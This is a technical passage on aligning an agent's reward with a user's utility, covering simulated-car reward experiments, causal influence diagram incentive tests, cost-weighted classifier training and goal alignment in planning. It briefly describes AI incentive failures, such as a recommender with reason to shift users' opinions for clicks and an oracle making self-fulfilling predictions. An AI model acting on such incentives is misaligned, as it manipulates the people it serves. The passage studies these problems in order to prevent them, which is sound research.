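The second repair is to take away the agent's choice. When a slower car is ahead in its lane, Shapiro and Gervasio's simulated car can cruise, slow down or move to either side, but not speed up. In an emergency it can only brake, so omitting the jolt from the reward doesn't affect its decision, however violent the jolt is.

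Removing an action closes a path completely only if the remaining actions all have the same effect along it. Without hard braking, the car can still choose between slowing down gently and cruising, which differ slightly in how much they jolt the passenger. Removing an action can also hurt the user. Functional alignment compares the agent's choice only with the other actions available to it, so a car that is not allowed to change lanes can be perfectly aligned even if its passenger spends an hour behind a lorry. Using a surrogate requires the designer to add a sensor and ask the user some questions, but it keeps the useful action available.

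### The price of a condition that designers can always meet

Designers can establish structural alignment for any user and any agent. Shapiro and Gervasio point out that X can be the full set of the agent's actions D and observations O. D and O then add no information beyond X, so the condition holds trivially.

This solution requires the user to supply an expected utility for every combination of observation and action. The driving experiments suggest how many combinations there could be. A "flat" plan that allowed every feasible action in every situation contained more than 20,000 state-action pairs, while the hand-written driving program contained 24. At ten seconds per pair, a passenger would need more than 55 hours for the flat plan and four minutes for the program.

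Shapiro and Gervasio counted these pairs to explain a difference in learning speed. They expected the program to learn faster but end with a lower reward, because it permits fewer policies. It learned about a hundred times faster than the flat agent and still had a higher reward after 250,000 iterations, because the flat agent had not found the better policy. A program that rules out poor choices can therefore shorten training and questioning.

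The questions are also harder to answer without surrogates. A passenger can judge from experience how bad a given jolt is. But the passenger has to predict what will happen, as well as judge it, to say how good it is to slow down by two miles an hour with a car forty metres ahead and another closing from behind. If traffic patterns change, all those predictions may need revising, while the judgement of a jolt may stand.

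Designers can shorten the list by dropping observations that cannot help. If an observation is independent of the utility the agent can influence, given the decision and the other observations, it doesn't change any action's expected utility. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give the example of a walking distance estimated only from the step count, which adds nothing if the system already has the step count. Similarly, a car that records the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead doesn't need a separate entry for the time to impact calculated from them.

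The work this check takes also depends on how the user's utility breaks into parts. Vassend defines the value of x given y as the utility x adds when y already holds, u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y), and proposes using causal knowledge to constrain these values. Given a variable's direct effects, the value it adds should not depend on anything else, except possibly its own causes. For example, the value of an antibiotic may depend on a patient's risk factor for an adverse reaction, but not once we know whether the symptoms eased and whether the reaction occurred.

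Under this principle, total utility is a sum with one term for each variable, involving only that variable and its direct effects. For 20 two-valued variables, a complete table of utilities has 2²⁰ entries, or about a million. If each variable has at most two direct effects, Vassend's bound is 20 × 2³ = 160 questions. Writing utility as this sum makes U easier to state in the user's own terms and shows the designer which variables need an arrow into the user's utility.

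The saving depends on the diagram including every shared effect of its variables, a condition Vassend calls value sufficiency. For example, reading and a swaying car might together make a passenger sick. A diagram that omits sickness would wrongly imply that the value of a steady ride doesn't depend on whether the passenger is reading. The principle also describes what preferences ought to be given the causal facts, so a real passenger's answers may not fit it.

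Vassend's graphical test cannot replace the path check, because independence of value follows different rules from independence of probability. Knowing a common effect makes its two causes independent in value but dependent in probability, as in the rough road example.

### The sense in which the condition is necessary

One agent in one environment can make good choices without structural alignment, although Shapiro and Shachter call their conditions necessary for trust. Suppose slowing down leaves a wider gap and jolts the passenger less than changing lanes. A car rewarded only for a wider gap will then slow down, as the passenger would wish, even though its choice also affects the passenger through the jolt, which the reward ignores.

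A designer who knew all the probabilities could even arrange such luck. Suppose slowing down leaves a wide gap with probability 0.7 and changing lanes does so with probability 0.6, but the passenger prefers to change lanes because it jolts less. A reward of 1 for a narrow gap would produce the right choice, since the expected reward is 0.4 for changing lanes and 0.3 for slowing down. The passenger doesn't like narrow gaps, and the reward works only because changing lanes makes them more likely. On another road, where changing lanes leaves a wide gap with probability 0.8, its expected reward is only 0.2 and the car slows down, although changing lanes is now better for both the gap and the jolt.

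The word "necessary" makes sense only for a guarantee that covers many cases, here every choice of utilities and probabilities that the diagram's arrows permit. If X blocks every path from the decision and the observations to U, then for every such choice, some reward on X makes the agent choose as the user would. This guarantee fails if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to U without passing through X. For example, each variable on the chain could copy the one before it, so that U is 1 after one action and 0 after the other, while nothing in X depends on the decision. Every reward on X then gives the two actions the same score, so none can make the agent prefer the better one.

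Open paths from the observations can cause the same problem. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses an example in which an agent earns 1 if its decision matches a fair coin and 0 otherwise. The agent can always earn 1 if it sees the coin, but can expect only 0.5 if it does not. Suppose this payoff is the user's utility, and X contains a copy of the decision but not the coin. A reward that depends only on X either favours the same action after heads and tails or favours neither action, so the agent cannot be relied on to match the coin.

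Constructions of this kind are needed because utility can depend on a decision even when expected utility does not. By a standard result that Everitt, Ortega and colleagues cite, an open path implies dependence for at least some parameter values. But a manoeuvre might make a ride more variable and leave its expected utility unchanged, so this effect would not change the agent's choice. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues make the same point about an earlier attempt to prove that a graphical test was complete. That attempt showed that utility could depend on an observation, but not that the observation could raise expected utility.

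The full independence condition is stricter than good choices require, even over the whole class, because an observation may predict a part of the user's utility that no action can affect. For example, if the car's thermometer predicts how much a passenger will enjoy the beach after the drive, and that enjoyment simply adds to the value of the ride, leaving the temperature out of the reward does no harm. Splitting U into separate terms and checking only those downstream of the decision avoids this false alarm.

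A failed check therefore means that the diagram alone cannot guarantee good choices, though the agent may still choose well. To say anything more, the designer needs numbers, including how much an omitted feature could reduce the user's utility. The more users and roads one design has to serve, the less the designer can rely on those numbers being favourable.

### What the agent has reason to observe or control

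The path check tests whether the agent affects the user through variables its reward ignores. Researchers use causal influence diagrams, in which every arrow stands for a cause, to work out which variables an agent has reason to observe or control. For an agent that makes one decision, Everitt and colleagues give graphical tests for four properties of this kind that a variable V can have. Each test is sound, meaning that a variable it rules out never has the property, and complete, meaning that a variable it admits has the property in at least one numerical model that fits the diagram. In the tests below, "utility" means whatever the agent maximises, and a directed path is one that follows the arrows.

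| Question | What the diagram must contain |
|---|---|
| Would observing V help the agent? | V is not downstream of the decision, and an open path joins it to utility that the decision can affect, given the decision and the other observations |
| Must every best policy respond to V? | A directed path from V to the decision, after deleting the arrows from useless observations |
| Would setting V directly help the agent? | A directed path from V to utility, after the same deletion |
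| Can the agent use its decision to gain utility through V? | A directed path from the decision through V to utility |

A variable can be worth observing without being worth controlling, and vice versa. In the fitness example, dirty gym clothes are worth observing because they are evidence of exercise, but dirtying them some other way would not improve anyone's fitness. If the system already knows exactly how the step counter works, information about its designer is useless, but making the designer more skilled would still have helped, since it could have led to a better counter.

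Applying the last test to the agent's reward shows what the agent might deliberately influence. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks, so the system may have reason to shift those opinions, for example with emotional posts that make clicks easier to predict. They suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system then has no reason to change the user's opinions, because they no longer affect its reward.

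This repair does not establish structural alignment. The posts may still change the user's opinions as a side effect, and if the user cares about that, the path posts → opinions → U does not pass through the reward's only feature. The incentive test excludes side effects by design. A car rewarded only for the gap has no incentive to jolt its passenger, but its driving jolts them anyway. The two tests catch different faults, so a designer should run both the incentive test, with R as the agent's objective, and the path check, with U as the end point.

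A question-answering system shows the same difference. If it earns reward when its prediction comes true, it may have reason to make self-fulfilling predictions, such as predicting a bankruptcy and thereby frightening off investors. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues analyse a remedy by Stuart Armstrong, the "counterfactual oracle". A coin flip decides whether anyone reads the answer. The system's reward is fixed at 0 if someone does, and otherwise the system is scored against the true outcome. It therefore never has both a reason to influence the world and the means to do so. But when people read the answer, the reward doesn't depend on anything, so the path check fails completely. The user then relies on the system giving the same answer whether or not anyone reads it.

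Most agents make more than one decision. Everitt and colleagues note that many such cases can be modeled as a single decision, the choice of a whole policy. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the first complete test for the value of an observation in diagrams with several decisions. The test applies only if the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier, which is always possible if it remembers everything it saw and did. The test deletes arrows from useless observations one at a time, because deleting one can make another useless, and the order doesn't affect the result. It does not cover the value of the agent remembering its own past decisions.

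All these tests give qualitative answers, which are useful when the exact probabilities are unknown but cannot rank one incentive against another. The tests also depend on having the right arrows in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues observe that many arrows follow from the designers' own choices about the agent and its objective. For the car, these include the arrows from its sensors to its decision and from its features to its reward. The arrows from the car's motion to the passenger's calm have to be found through experiments with passengers, and if the diagram omits one of those routes, a misaligned car can pass the check.

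## Building the agent's reward from the user's expected utility

Once designers have found features X that satisfy structural alignment, a single formula gives them the reward:

R(x) = E[U | x].

The reward for each combination of feature values x is the user's expected utility when those values occur. If gentle stops are worth 7 to the passenger on average, the car receives a reward of 7 for a gentle stop. Shapiro and Gervasio describe this step as a numerical change to the reward that produces functional alignment, and refer to Shapiro's thesis for the proof. The result follows in four steps from the rules for expected values.

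### Why the agent and the user rank actions alike

After an observation o, the agent scores each action d by its expected reward.

1. E[R | o, d] = Σₓ Pr(x | o, d) · R(x). The score is an average of the rewards, weighted by how likely each x is after that action.
2. This equals Σₓ Pr(x | o, d) · E[U | x], because the designers set R(x) to E[U | x].
3. This equals Σₓ Pr(x | o, d) · E[U | x, o, d]. Under structural alignment, someone who already knows x learns nothing more about the user's utility from o and d.
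4. This equals E[U | o, d], because averaging the expected utility at each x over all the possible x gives the overall expected utility.

The agent's score for every action is therefore the user's expected utility for that action, and the two agree on the best one.

The proof also shows that, under structural alignment, E[U | x] doesn't depend on the car's policy. In general, the user's average utility at a given x could vary with how often the car brakes. Structural alignment makes this average the same for every observation and action that can lead to x, so designers can measure it with one style of driving and use it for a car that later learns another.

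This construction gives more than functional alignment, which only concerns the agent's top choice. If training leaves the car with an action that scores 2 below the best, the passenger loses exactly 2 units of expected utility. If the car might face any probabilities for the values of X, only a positive affine change to this reward is safe, as in the airport short cut example.

### A braking decision in numbers

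Suppose a passenger's utility is 10 if they are calm and 0 if they are not, and the car's only reward feature is the gap to the next car after it acts. The passenger is calm with probability 0.9 after a long gap and 0.5 after a short one. The rewards are then:

- R(long) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- R(short) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Braking leaves a long gap with probability 0.8, and cruising does so with probability 0.3. The car's scores are:

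- Brake: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2
- Cruise: 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.2

The car brakes. The passenger calculates the same probabilities of being calm, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 after braking and 0.62 after cruising.

Now suppose that braking itself upsets the passenger and cuts the chance of calm by 0.4 at either gap, to 0.5 at a long gap and 0.1 at a short one. Braking then gives the passenger an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, while cruising still gives 6.2. With the old rewards, the car still scores braking at 8.2, so it brakes, and the passenger's expected utility is 2 lower than if it had cruised.

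Collecting more data would not correct this mistake as long as the gap is the only feature. Suppose the designers record many rides, with and without braking, and average the passenger's calm at each gap. The passenger would be calm at least half the time after a long gap, even if the car always braked, and at most half the time after a short gap, even if it never did. The long gap therefore gets the higher reward whatever the mix of rides, and the car brakes.

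Adding braking to X restores agreement. The designers now need four rewards:

| | Long gap | Short gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 9 | 5 |
| Brake | 5 | 1 |

The car now scores braking at 4.2 and cruising at 6.2, so it cruises. One of Shapiro and Gervasio's simulated cars, the "goldfish driver", also has actions among its reward features. It drives as if it were carrying a fishbowl, and its reward penalises slowing down, speeding up and changing lanes. But if the jolt, rather than braking itself, upsets the passenger, measured jolt is a better feature because it lets the car tell a gentle stop from a violent one.

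### Asking the user

Behind each reward are a judgement of value and a prediction. If Y contains everything that U depends on, then

R(x) = Σᵧ Pr(y | x) · U(y).

The user supplies U(y), the value of each outcome y in their own terms. Pr(y | x) is the probability of that outcome given features x in the car's terms. Shapiro and Gervasio propose "assessment experiments" that pair each situation the agent perceives with the corresponding situation for the user, and they set the agent's reward to the user's expected utility.

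The textbook way to measure an outcome's utility is to offer a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble. In the slow lorry example, the best ride was calm and punctual, worth 100, and the worst was frightening and late, worth 0. The designer asks whether the passenger would rather have a calm but late ride for certain, or the best ride with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the passenger is indifferent when p is 0.8, the calm but late ride is worth 80. Asking the passenger to rate each ride out of 100 is quicker, but the car will use these numbers to weigh risks, and people's ratings may not match the gambles they would accept.

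The predictions come from test rides in which designers arrange long and short gaps, then ask the passengers whether they were calm. About 100 rides at each gap would be enough to estimate a probability near 0.5 to within roughly 0.1. That is accurate enough for the first braking example, where the car chooses correctly as long as the long gap gets a higher reward than the short one. It may not be accurate enough when the car has to weigh a long gap against a strong jolt.

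A designer could save effort by asking only how good a ride with a short gap is, but the passenger may then predict badly what that ride would be like. *Goal Alignment* (2023) argues that what a user tells a system is skewed by the user's beliefs about the agent, which may differ from the agent's own model. For example, a passenger who assumes that the car always brakes gently may rate long gaps highly, even if this car gets them by braking hard. The passenger's values are accurate, but the rating applies to a car that brakes gently.

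The number of questions grows quickly with the number of features. With five levels for each feature, three features have 5³ = 125 combinations and six have 15,625. If the reward is a sum with one term per feature, three features need at most 15 values. But the reward may not be a sum over the car's features even if the utility is a sum over the things the passenger cares about. Suppose the passenger's utility is the value of calm plus the value of punctuality, and a jolt is much more frightening when the gap is short. The designers then need 25 values for jolt and gap together and five for delay, 30 in total.

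Shapiro and Gervasio's simulated drivers use linear rewards, with one weight for each feature. This form is simple, but it fits the user's utility only if each extra unit of a feature matters as much as the last. Going from a strong jolt to a violent one may matter far more to a passenger than going from a faint jolt to a mild one.

Good surrogates reduce the number of questions further because one answer covers many situations. With ten distances ahead, ten behind and six actions, the passenger would have to assess 600 combinations. If the passenger cares about these only because they affect how hard the car jolts, and the jolt has five levels, five answers are enough. Shapiro and Gervasio also planned to let the car learn from a passenger's corrections on the road.

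In practice, designers often skip assessment. Knox and colleagues found that trial and error was pervasive in the design of driving rewards. Designers watch the behaviour a reward produces and adjust the reward until the driving looks right. The result may depend on chance features of the test roads, as the reward for narrow gaps did in the previous section. An assessed reward has a meaning apart from the behaviour it produces, so designers can check it against the passenger's answers before the car drives.

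### What "be all you can be" guarantees

The proof holds for any values of Pr(x | o, d), so designers can fix the reward before the agent knows what effects its actions have. For example, a car might learn that braking leaves a long gap less often on a new road than it did on earlier ones. Its scores would change, but they would still be the passenger's expected utilities under the car's current beliefs.

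This is why Shapiro and Gervasio can guarantee, before the agent starts learning, that an aligned agent will do everything it can for its user. They expect this "be all you can be" guarantee to make people more willing to trust highly autonomous agents.

The guarantee also helps users rank agents by how well they can be expected to behave, which was one of Shapiro and Shachter's aims. Suppose two agents are aligned with the same user and have accurate beliefs. If the first can take every action and make every observation that the second can, the user can expect to do at least as well with the first, because it can ignore any extra abilities and uses them only when they raise the user's expected utility.

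Extra abilities can make a misaligned agent worse for its user. In the example where braking upsets the passenger, a car that can only cruise gives the passenger a utility of 6.2. If the car can also brake but is rewarded only for the gap, it brakes, and the passenger's utility falls to 4.2. A designer who cannot establish alignment may therefore have good reason to leave out an ability that would improve an aligned car.

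### Where the guarantee stops

An agent with poor sensors may achieve little even when it does everything it can. Suppose half of all days are wet and the car can't detect which ones. Braking leaves a long gap with probability 0.9 on a dry road but only 0.1 on a wet one, where the car slides. Over all days, braking scores 7.0 and cruising 6.2, so the car always brakes. With a sensor for wet roads, it would brake on dry days and cruise on wet ones, for an average of 7.4. The car without the sensor is perfectly aligned, but its passenger is worse off by an average of 0.4 per ride. For this reason, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) weigh an agent's accuracy and reach separately from its values in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*.

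How the agent learns is also part of its skill. Icarus, the language of Shapiro and Gervasio's driving program, estimates the long-run reward of each option as a linear function of the car's current observations. If the real relationship is curved, as when an extra metre of distance matters much more at five metres than at fifty, the car may choose wrongly even with a perfect reward.

The result is also limited because the proof uses the same Pr(x | o, d) for the agent's score and the user's expected utility. If the car wrongly assigns probability 0.9 to cruising leaving a long gap, it scores cruising at 8.6 and braking at 8.2. It therefore cruises, which gives the passenger an expected utility of 6.2. Further driving should correct this error, since the car can measure the gap.

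The passenger's beliefs can also be wrong. A passenger who thinks braking has only a 0.2 probability of leaving a long gap would score braking at 5.8 and prefer to cruise. If the car's estimate is accurate, braking is better by the passenger's own utility function, even though the passenger objects. The blog post *Policy Alignment* claims that an agent that learns someone's utility function and tries to optimise it is still not perfectly aligned with them, and differing beliefs are one way this can happen. A definition of functional alignment has to specify whether the user's preferred action is the one they would choose with their own beliefs, the agent's beliefs or accurate beliefs. Accurate beliefs give the user the best chance of a good ride, though the user may not recognise this at the time.

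A drive involves many decisions, and the car's total reward is a sum over time, but the passenger's utility may not be. Suppose a passenger judges a ride by its worst moment. One route has ten jolts of strength 1, and another has a single jolt of strength 6. If each jolt reduces the car's reward by the jolt's strength, the car loses 10 on the first route and 6 on the second, so it takes the second, although the passenger prefers the first.

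The designers can fix this by giving the car a memory of the worst jolt so far and penalising a new jolt only by the amount it exceeds that record. Jolts of 1, 3, 2 and 6 then incur penalties of 1, 2, 0 and 3, which add up to 6, the strength of the worst jolt. But Shapiro and Gervasio's agent discounts future rewards, so the penalties no longer add up to the strength of the worst jolt. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a jolt ten steps away counts for 35% of its full penalty, so the car can reduce its penalty by postponing a jolt even if the passenger doesn't care when it comes.

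A change in the link between x and y is the hardest to detect after deployment. Suppose the car moves to a crowded motorway where other drivers cut into any long gap, which makes the passenger nervous. The chance of calm is now 0.6 with a long gap and 0.8 with a short one. Braking is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 to the passenger, and cruising is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4. The car still has rewards of 9 for a long gap and 5 for a short one, so it brakes and the passenger loses 1 unit of expected utility.

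The car can't learn about this change by driving more. It can observe gaps and so keep its estimates of Pr(x | o, d) up to date, but it can't observe calm, and its reward still uses the old Pr(y | x). Designers have to question passengers again from time to time, especially when the car starts to serve new roads or new people. They could also add the missing cause, the number of cars cutting in, to X.

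### Including the user's costs in training

The construction defines what the agent should maximise when it chooses, but not how it should learn to predict the results of its actions. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that guiding this learning with the user's utility did not help in two standard image-classification tasks. Designers might reasonably expect it to help, because it would direct the agent's learning to the mistakes that matter most. The paper calls this expectation the "aligned learning premise".

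Their main example is a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, where missing a case is far worse than raising a false alarm. They distinguish two kinds of alignment. External alignment holds if the training objective leads to a system whose final decisions maximise the person's expected utility. Internal alignment holds if training produces a model that does as well as possible on that objective. External alignment is close to functional alignment, though it also requires the model to have learned well from the images.

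Autor and colleagues compared two procedures. In weighted training, errors on one chosen class count 99 times as much as errors on any other. In ex post weighting, the model is trained with all errors counting equally, and the designers then adjust its predictions. If the model gives class y the probability q(y) and that class has weight w(y), the adjusted prediction is w(y)q(y) divided by the sum of these products over all classes. With two classes, where pneumonia has weight 99 and the other class has weight 1, a 5% chance of pneumonia becomes 99 × 0.05 / (99 × 0.05 + 0.95), or about 84%. The system reports pneumonia whenever the unadjusted probability is above 1%, because the adjusted probability is then above 50%.

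The X-ray experiment used a 121-layer neural network and 91,324 images with one label each, split 70% for training and the rest for validation and testing. Two other experiments adapted an image model to collections of everyday pictures, giving the extra weight to cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. Each procedure ran five times, with the weights scaled so that guessing from class frequencies had the same expected loss under both procedures. This scaling keeps a simple difference in the size of the loss from driving the results.

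The table gives averages over the five runs. The loss counts errors with the 99-to-1 weights, so lower is better, and utility measures the value of the final classifications, so higher is better.

| Class given extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post weighting | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
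| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post weighting had a lower average loss than weighted training in every case, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. In every case except infiltration, its worst run had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. Its loss was also 3.7% lower in another X-ray test, where the weights compensated for some diseases being rare instead of reflecting which errors were more serious. The gains in utility were smaller, and for two of the diseases utility was the same to three decimal places. This is unsurprising, since changing a predicted probability often leaves the final classification the same.

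These figures use each run's best result on the test images, which understates the loss for both procedures. That choice cannot explain the pneumonia result, where ex post weighting had the lower loss after every pass through the training data in every run. A model trained without the costs and not adjusted afterward had a higher weighted loss than one trained with them, but applying the same costs after training gave a lower loss than either.

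Autor and colleagues explain this by separating a classifier's two tasks, learning how likely each class is and choosing what to predict given those probabilities. A heavy weight gives the right incentive for the choice but can weaken the incentive to learn. Suppose further training would let a model tell apart two groups of patients, one with a 30% chance of pneumonia and one with a 60% chance. With 99-to-1 weights, the best predictions for the two groups are about 97.7% and 99.3%. Because these are so close, telling the groups apart barely reduces the loss, and training puts little pressure on the model to learn the difference. If all the weight were on pneumonia, the model could minimize its loss by predicting pneumonia for everyone, so it would have nothing to learn.

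However, Autor and colleagues note that the incentive to learn is stronger with weights at extreme probabilities, so weighted training might be better where early learning is very easy.

Other experiments support a weaker conclusion, that including costs in training rarely helps. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) compared several ways to include them, such as reweighting and resampling the data. None consistently beat ordinary training on real datasets, where the differences were small and went in both directions. The only clear benefit was on a synthetic dataset.

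*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) gives a mathematical case in which weighting helps. It studies retraining only a model's last layer and measures the highest error rate among the classes. Weighted training gives a lower error than unweighted training when the classes are only mildly separated, but a higher one when they are far apart. However, the unweighted model isn't adjusted after training, so the result doesn't compare weighted training with ex post weighting.

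A more serious objection is that accuracy may be the wrong aim for a model whose predictions people combine with their own checks and other sources. *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) shows that maximising such a model's overall accuracy is generally not optimal. If doctors already recognise every obvious case of pneumonia, for example, better accuracy on those cases does not help them. Bryan and Gans study models that give only coarse predictions, so the designer must choose which distinctions to keep. Applying costs afterwards works best when the model reports detailed probabilities, because a later adjustment cannot recover a distinction the model never made.

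The results are consistent with the formula R(x) = E[U | x], whose proof takes the agent's probabilities as given. But they suggest that a car which predicts the results of its actions should learn those predictions for accuracy and apply the passenger's utility only when it chooses. Applying the utility during learning as well can count it twice. If the car's predictor were trained with 99 times the weight on short gaps, it would predict a short gap with probability 0.96 instead of 0.2 after braking, and 0.996 instead of 0.7 after cruising. With rewards of 9 for a long gap and 5 for a short one, braking would then score about 5.16 and cruising about 5.02, which shrinks braking's advantage from 2 to about 0.14. If the delay from braking also reduced the passenger's utility by 0.5, the car would wrongly cruise.

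Designers who know the weights can undo their effect on the predictions. Autor and colleagues show that dividing each prediction by its class's weight, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, recovers the underlying probabilities. In the driving example, this turns 0.96 back into 0.2. This correction does not recover anything the model failed to learn because of the weights.

This separation is harder to make in an agent like Shapiro and Gervasio's, which learns the long-run value of each action directly from its rewards and has no separate predictor that could train for accuracy first. Autor and colleagues leave sequential decisions out of their analysis, so their experiments do not show whether a reward equal to the user's expected utility would also weaken learning in such an agent.

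## Worked cases from driving, planning and human-robot teams

Researchers have tried out parts of this theory in three settings. In the driving experiments, they changed a simulated car's reward and recorded how it drove, with no passenger. In the planning experiments, they hid part of a simulated user's goal from a robot and counted the questions it had to ask. Only the experiments with human-robot teams involved real people, who took advice from a robot during a search mission and reported how much they trusted it.

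### One driving program under four rewards

Shapiro and Langley (2002), in *Separating Skills from Preference*, gave the simulated motorway car one driving program and trained it with four rewards. They were testing their separation hypothesis, that designers can specify an agent's permitted actions separately from its preferences among them.

The Icarus program responds to the first situation that applies in a ranked list: an imminent collision, a slower car ahead, a speed that is off target, and a faster car behind. If none applies, the car cruises.

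| Driver | Features X in the reward | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Difference from target speed | Small differences |
| Safe | Times to impact with the cars ahead and behind | Long times |
| Goldfish | Slowing down, speeding up, changing lanes | Few manoeuvres |
| Reckless | Both times to impact, difference from target speed | Short times, small differences |

The experiment tested whether a designer can change what the car does by changing its reward, which structural and functional alignment both rely on in practice. It could not test either kind of alignment, because the passengers exist only in the drivers' names, so these drivers have an R and an X but no U.

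The learning method, SHARSHA, adapts the standard method SARSA. After each step, SARSA updates its estimate of the long-run reward for one action in one state. SHARSHA updates the estimates at every level of the program that led to the action, such as "drive", "avoid trouble ahead" and "slow down".

The four drivers learned very different habits. Shapiro and Gervasio compare them on difference from target speed, following distance, lane changes, speed changes and "cutoffs", which are lane changes in front of a faster car. The safe driver kept the longest following distance. It also strayed furthest from its target speed, which is not part of its reward. The goldfish driver cut off the fewest cars but followed the car ahead most closely, and the airport driver followed almost as closely. Shapiro and Gervasio attribute this to a cruise control effect, in which a car that avoids changing speed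 creeps up on the one in front.

These habits show what happens to features that a reward leaves out. A passenger who wanted both safety and punctuality would lose time with the safe driver, because its reward doesn't penalize lost time. The goldfish driver may not suit a passenger with a goldfish. It follows closely, which leaves less room to avoid an emergency stop, and such a stop would tip over a real fishbowl. The comparison doesn't include emergency stops, so it doesn't show whether a real fish would survive.

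The program has 24 state-action pairs, compared with 20,000 for the flat plan, and it learned a hundred times faster. That gain is also measured in terms of R, so a passenger would benefit from it only if R matched that passenger's utility, which nobody measured.

Shapiro and Gervasio planned an experiment that would come closer to measuring it. A passenger would call out corrections such as "Slow down!", and the car would obey if the program permitted the action. If it had been cruising, it would also adjust its weights so that slowing down scored higher than cruising in that situation. They planned to track how often the passenger corrected the car and to ask about satisfaction in a questionnaire. They expected corrections to become rarer but to level off at a minimum set by the best policy the program can express. For example, a passenger who wants the car to speed up behind a slower one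 will keep complaining, because the program never allows it. They predicted that more parameters in the value estimates would lower this minimum but make the car slower to reach it.

### When the user misjudges what the agent will do

Shapiro and Langley knew exactly what their car could do. Ordinary users often don't know what an agent can do, and they leave out of their instructions whatever they take for granted. In *Goal Alignment*, Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan study this problem in its simplest form, where each action's effect is certain. They treat a state as a list of facts and a goal as a list of facts that must be true at the end.

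In one example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The user wants good tea leaves but doesn't say so. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, and the quickest plan uses those. In the notation used so far, U is 1 if the final state contains every fact in the user's true goal and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if the final state contains the facts the user stated, so X contains only "tea is made". The robot's choice of leaves affects U without passing through X, so structural alignment fails.

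Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if at least one plan achieves it in the robot's world without achieving the true goal. This definition is strict because it counts plans the robot would never choose.

Suppose the user also explains how to make the tea: fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot cannot climb ladders, which the user doesn't know. The plan is useless as a set of instructions, but it is good evidence of what the user wants. The robot uses it as follows:

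1. It simulates the plan in the world as the user pictures it, and lists the facts that would be true at the end. The true goal must be somewhere in this list.
2. It looks for a plan of its own that achieves the whole list. If it finds one, it needs no questions.
3. Otherwise it asks whether the user cares about a particular fact, starting with the questions most likely to settle whether it can succeed.
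4. After a "yes", it gives up if it can't achieve all the confirmed facts together with the stated goal. After a "no", it drops that fact and looks for a plan that achieves everything confirmed or not yet asked about.

To choose its questions, the robot estimates how likely each fact f is to belong to the true goal:

p(f) ∝ exp(−β · |C − C_f|).

C is the number of steps in the user's plan. In the user's picture, C_f is the number of steps in the shortest plan that achieves both the stated goal and f. A larger β means the user is assumed to plan more efficiently. The idea is that a fact that explains why the user's plan is so long is probably one the user wants.

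The tea plan has five steps. With β = 1, "good leaves" and "the robot used the ladder" each get a weight of 1, because achieving either takes all five steps. "The ladder is by the cupboard" takes four steps, so its weight is about 0.37. "The tea contains water" gets only 0.05, because the shortest plan for making any tea achieves it in two steps. The user would certainly insist on water, but the low weight does little harm, because it affects only the order of the questions and the robot treats every fact it hasn't asked about as required.

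The robot can achieve every fact except having used the ladder. Once the user says this doesn't matter, the robot can plan to achieve the others. In ten runs it asked an average of 4.2 questions and at most eight, so the ladder question evidently did not always come first.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, running each ten times. They created the stated goal by deleting one fact from each problem's goal, and the user's mistaken picture of the actions by randomly deleting some of their preconditions and effects. They compared the method with asking about every candidate fact.

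| Type of problem | Candidate facts | Problems needing no questions | Average questions in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 3–8 | 0 of 5 | 2.6–7.3 |
| Driverlog | 21–26 | 4 of 5 | 14.1 |
| Elevators | 24–25 | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14 |
| Logistics | 12–13 | 2 of 5 | 9.8–10.8 |
| Rover | 42–69 | 4 of 5 | 29.3 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot asked nothing because it could achieve everything that the user's plan would have achieved. It avoided questions by doing more than the user may have wanted, without needing to choose questions well. Similarly, a robot that could climb would have fetched the ladder whether or not the user cared about it. Where the robot had to ask, the reduction in questions varied widely, and in Blocksworld it still asked about 84–95% of the candidates.

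### When the user writes a reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, extend the idea to rewards and uncertain outcomes. The user expects the robot to visit some states and avoid others, and writes a reward R whose best policies would do so in the world as the user pictures it. We can set U to 1 for a policy that meets all these expectations and 0 for any other, and let X be the states and actions that R scores. R is misspecified if any of its best policies in the robot's actual world breaks an expectation. Ruling this out is close to functional alignment, which requires everything that is best under R to be best under U.

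There are provably cases where no reward works both in the real world and in the world as the user believes it to be. Suppose a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the user is mistaken about which is which. Any reward that seems right to the user must then favour the unsafe switch.

The example depends on a formal setting in which rewards attach to actions taken in states. The robot can't act in either end state, so a reward can only favour a switch. A reward for arriving in the safe state would work in both worlds. The theorem is therefore a good argument for rewarding outcomes instead of ways of achieving them. Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed did not do this.

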